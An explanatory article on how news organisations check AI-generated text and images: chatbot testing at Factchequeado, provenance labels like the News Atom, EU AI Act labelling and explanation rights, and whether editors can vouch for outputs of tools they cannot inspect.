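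Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, also tests its chatbot, Chat Migrante. The chatbot draws on selected official sources and Factchequeado's own journalism. Factchequeado negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier and runs its own every two weeks. Such tests suit a chatbot because no editor can approve each answer before the user reads it.

Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, recommends that people also look for patterns across many outputs. James Fletcher of the BBC gave the example of translation, where one text that refers to a doctor as "he" may be correct, but 10,000 texts can show that the software tends to use male pronouns. However, a review of patterns would probably miss a single quotation attributed to the wrong person.

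Psychological research gives another reason not to depend on individual checks. Sharma's article cites a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran three studies with 1,372 participants. People adopted AI answers the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and using AI still made them more confident. An editor who approves a summary too quickly may therefore feel no doubt about it.

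Sharma's article is journalism, not a formal study. It shows that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are or whether they reduce errors.

### Building editorial rules into the software

Some newsrooms also want software to enforce their standards before a person sees the text. In 2019, JP/Politikens began work with four universities on a "Values Compass" for publishers to define their role in society before they choose any technology. Publishers have to turn these values into rules that a program can test if the values are to affect what it writes.

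Sannuta Raghu of Scroll developed the "News Atom", one possible basis for such rules. It labels each sentence of a piece of journalism with its origin, the person or body it is attributed to, and its editorial context. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether the News Atom could become a common standard.

Suppose a newsroom with an archive labelled this way builds an assistant that may pass an editor only sentences that link to a stored record. A reporter asks the assistant for background on a housing plan.

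| Sentence in the draft | Linked record | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the plan by six votes to three. | Council minutes, page 4 | The editor opens the minutes and keeps the sentence |
| Residents fear more traffic. | An interview with one resident | The editor changes "Residents" to "One resident" |
| The plan is popular with young families. | None | The software removes the sentence |

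The rule removes the unsupported claim without anyone having to know why the model wrote it. But the software checks only that a link exists. It took a person to notice that one resident had become "residents", and an editor short of time might have missed it. Two accurate sentences can also mislead side by side, for example if the second implies a motive for the first.

These labels may be lost once articles leave the newsroom. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at *Der Spiegel*, complained that AI systems the magazine does not control take its articles apart, reassemble them and attach the magazine's name. Readers would see where each sentence came from only if those systems kept the labels. *Der Spiegel* is working with companies including Google on how their products attribute its journalism.

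### When a newsroom must label AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that use AI systems professionally to apply certain labels. The rules differ for pictures and text.

For pictures, audio and video, the duty covers "deep fakes", meaning AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and could falsely appear authentic. For text, it covers anything published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text, unlike pictures, is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

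The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, published guidelines in July that include many examples. The table applies them to a newsroom.

| Case | Label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A generated summary of an article about a town council appears online without review | Yes | It informs the public on a matter of public interest |
| An editor checks the same summary for accuracy and the publisher takes responsibility | No | It meets both conditions of the exemption |
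| A second AI system edits an article and a person checks only the grammar | Yes | A superficial check does not count as review |
| Software rewrites part of an article after the editor has approved it | Yes | A substantive change after approval ends the exemption |
| A chatbot summarises the news for the one person who asked | No | Nobody has published the text |
| A picture editor approves a realistic generated image of two real politicians meeting | Yes | The exemption covers only text |
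| A picture desk corrects the colours of a news photograph | Usually no | The change hardly affects whether the scene appears authentic |
| A generated image shows a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | It does not appear authentic |

The picture desk has to use its judgement on edits that fall between colour correction and a wholly invented scene. Removing a passer-by may be insignificant, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph can mislead people about what happened. Obvious satire needs only a discreet disclosure, but this lighter rule does not cover news reporting.

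The label must be visible or audible without special tools, so a hidden digital mark or a notice in the terms of use is not enough. However, a publisher may use a page like the terms of use to give the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. Readers of a reviewed article can therefore find out who is responsible for it, but may never learn that AI wrote it.

The exemption applies only if a person with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, including checking the facts. Approving it without real engagement does not count. A European newsroom would therefore have a legal reason to limit its editors' workload as Scroll does. A company that breaches the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

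Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups for the EU's voluntary code on labelling, is sceptical about how the exemption will work in practice. She told the Reuters Institute that it is easy to leave the cited passages unopened. A regulator could see from the publishing system that an editor had clicked "approve", but would find it much harder to tell what the editor had read.

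Researchers are still studying how newsrooms apply the rule. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) describes a project that compares what European news organisations tell their audiences with how those organisations interpret the law.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 50(4) requires only disclosure. Two other parts of EU law entitle people to reasons, though mainly when a decision seriously affects them.

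Article 86 of the AI Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, lets people ask an organisation that used an AI system in a decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by field, including employment, education, credit and biometrics. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

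The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with comparable effects. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

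The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" rules out one that only engineers can follow. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

| | AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learn | That AI made or altered the content | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the system used their data to reach the result |
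| News text | Covered unless an editor has reviewed it and someone holds responsibility | Not covered | Not normally covered |
| Image recognisers | Not covered, because the duty concerns generated or altered content | Some biometric systems | Covered if the system alone takes a significant decision about a person |

Readers have no right to an explanation of why a text generator called a council vote a defeat for the mayor, because the news story is not a decision about them. A photographer whose flood picture an archive program has labelled "street scene" has no such right either. But if an officer refuses someone entry at a border because of a face-recognition result, that person might be able to use Article 86 to get an explanation, even though a human made the final decision.

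Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amendment left the date of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, on which the right depends. Even after the postponed rules apply, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

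The labelling duty in Article 50(4) kept its original date. The amendment extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 only for companies that had to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing generators. The GDPR right is unchanged so far, although White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU is negotiating a separate proposal to change the GDPR.

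Readers and people refused credit have different rights for a sensible reason. A reader can check a report on a council vote against the minutes or another newspaper, but someone refused a phone contract has nothing to check a credit score against, so the explanation is their only way to find a mistake.

### Whether editors can answer for what they cannot inspect

For news text, EU law requires editors to examine what the model wrote, not how the model works. The way fact-checkers explain their own verdicts supports this approach. One fact-checker whom Warren and colleagues interviewed spoke of instinct and described research as chaotic, but wanted the published article to proceed step by step. Such an article justifies the verdict rather than faithfully recording how the fact-checker reached it, but readers can still check it against the sources. Similarly, an editor who has found "six votes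 to three" in the minutes can answer for that figure, however the model produced it.

This argument is much weaker when the model's output is the only evidence. If a detector gives a photograph a score of 93 percent and nobody can reach the photographer, an editor who calls the photograph fake in print is relying on the detector alone. One Polish fact-checker said that people have no reason to trust an opaque tool unconditionally. Another found it bizarre to use black boxes to show readers that they should not trust what they see online.

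Links to sources also let editors check only what a text includes. Suppose a text generator condenses 40 public comments on a housing plan into five quotations. All five may link to genuine comments even if the generator left out every objection from tenants. An editor who reads only the result cannot see the omission, and reading all 40 comments would take up most of the time saved.

In both cases the editor needs to know more about the tool, but an explanation of a single output may not reflect how the tool produced it. Tests give the editor a better basis for taking responsibility. A picture desk could run the detector on 200 of its own photographs, half of them altered by its staff, and count the mistakes. An editor could give the text generator sets of comments with a known share of objections and check how many of the objections appear in its output.

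Such tests take time and, for some tools, the supplier's cooperation, which Factchequeado secured by contract. An editor without either can still sign off the text, so readers will know whom to complain to, but this does little to prevent the error. Explanations of the model become useful when a test fails. If the tool keeps leaving out tenants' objections, a developer has to find out whether the cause is the instructions, the length limit or the model itself.
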